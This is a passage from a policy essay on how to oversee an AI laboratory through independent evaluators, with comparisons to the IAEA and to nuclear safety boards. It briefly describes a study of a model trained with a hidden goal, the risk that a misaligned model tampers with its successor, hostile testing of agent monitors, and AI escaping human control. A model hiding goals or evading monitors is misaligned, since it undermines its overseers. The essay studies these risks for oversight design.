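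| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Models in training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | An on-site team for six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic could have redacted all of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative about the pace of research. This is probably because METR had seen far more secrets the second time. Deeper access tends to improve reviewers' judgement but make it harder for the public to check.

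Anthropic said the redactions would remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a legitimate aim if faster progress is dangerous, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list important evidence it could not discuss. But Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, decided what to remove. Under their 1959 agreement, the IAEA and the WHO can each likewise decide what to withhold from the other.

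*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a good reason to care about missing evidence. An accountant can simply certify a company's books because the profession has agreed methods for checking them. There are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so even a conscientious assessor can be wrong, and other researchers need the evidence to find the mistake. After Chernobyl, analysts outside the IAEA's advisory group began to doubt the group's first explanation of the accident because they could work with the data released in Vienna.

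OpenAI's pilot has drawn a different complaint, that the access it gives assessors looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the access falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the work and considers the assessors credible. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least discount a finding that rests on poor access.

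Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of these arrangements, replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not truly independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It took no payment from Anthropic for assessing the company's research, but it acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

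Gyges published this in September, before METR reported that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. That finding suggests METR can be independent in practice. But the point about authority still holds, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation, as IAEA safety teams do in the countries they review.

### What each remedy would fix

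A separate evaluator would not share the builder's direct stake in the verdict, but separation would achieve little else without people and data. The WHO had a clear right to study Chernobyl's effects on health, but it left the main international assessment to the IAEA and had very few radiation specialists of its own. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. That was enough to question one claim about the company, but a permanent check on every large model would need far more.

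Access affects what evaluators can find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) all succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

Evaluators also need to start work before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers all its uses. Apollo also cites a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and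 arose during development, long before the final tests.

The evaluator would therefore need its own engineers and a guaranteed share of the laboratory's computing power. This would be expensive, and few people could do the work. Giving more people access to the weights would also make them easier to steal. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest that private auditors could check management and security under public supervision, while a public body tested the most dangerous models. This would be one way to save money. But if the laboratory had a monopoly, the evaluator would find it hard to recruit experts other than those who came from the laboratory and hoped to return. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods. A joint laboratory would need similar rules, and its evaluator would have to offer good enough careers that staff didn't depend on the laboratory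 for their next job.

A right to publish has far fewer drawbacks. It would stop the laboratory from withholding a bad result, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its accident estimates. The main risk is that a report might help thieves or secret projects. If the laboratory had no lawful rivals, commercial secrecy would be a weaker excuse for redactions, but the security argument would be stronger. A small panel independent of both the laboratory and the evaluator could decide on disputed redactions. The evaluator should also be free to say when missing evidence affected its conclusions, as METR was.

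Parliaments could also obtain the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full METR report from Anthropic. International organisations usually have legal immunity and could refuse a similar demand, so the laboratory's founding treaty would have to let legislators see redacted material.

Publication alone may change nothing, since the laboratory could disagree. The United States has tried something similar with its nuclear weapons plants, whose safety the Energy Department used to judge largely by itself. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has its own staff and publishes recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must answer publicly but may reject. A public argument may be enough for an old plant with a known fault, but it would be too slow if an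 AI laboratory wanted to release a dangerous model the following week.

Giving the evaluator the power to block a model would solve that problem. This power should cover large training runs and internal use as well as release, for the reasons Apollo gives. It would work best if a model stayed in the laboratory until the evaluator approved it, since a shortage of staff would then delay the model instead of letting it through. The evaluator could become too cautious, because it would get no credit for a model's benefits. A deadline for decisions, published reasons for each refusal and an appeal to scientists outside both bodies would help, although every appeal would give the laboratory another chance to wear the evaluator down.

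The last remedy is a second team paid to find faults. Its results are fairly easy to measure, unlike those of most oversight. Suppose colleagues secretly plant 20 faults in a model, and the team finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about three-quarters of the real faults, so there are about 40 and the team has missed about 10. Real faults may well be harder to find, so the team may have missed more.

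Paying for each fault would encourage the team to report trivial ones, so someone outside the laboratory would have to grade the faults by severity. METR has already done hostile testing of this kind on the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents. If the laboratory's director controlled the team's budget, the team would have reason to avoid the most embarrassing faults, so it would do better to report to the separate evaluator.

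If governments would accept only one of these remedies, it should be the evaluator with full access. A body that can block a model but cannot examine it properly will either approve whatever the laboratory shows it or refuse everything, and a fault-finding team with no one to report to is easy to ignore. Publication adds a lot and costs little, so there is not much reason to leave it out.

### Who would control the evaluator?

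The evaluator and the laboratory might still answer to the same governments, just as both halves of a divided IAEA would. If those governments had spent billions on a model, they could appoint a compliant head of the evaluator, or cut the evaluator's budget after it refused to approve the model. A treaty could make this harder by giving the head a long, nonrenewable term and setting the evaluator's budget for several years as a fixed share of the laboratory's.

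Countries outside the laboratory could also help choose the evaluator's head. A bad release would endanger them too, and they would have no say in the decision to release, so they would have good reason to want strict tests. But they might get few of the benefits, and some could block safe models to extract concessions. A board with seats for members and non-members, in which neither group could decide alone, seems a sensible compromise.

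None of this would bind a powerful member determined to have the model. Wasil gives the example of Russia, which supported Syria in the Security Council when other countries wanted tougher action over Syria's chemical weapons. The country hosting the laboratory's computers could seize them. Seizure would be less useful if several states each held part of the digital key needed to run the model, but any one of them could then delay a model that the evaluator had found safe.
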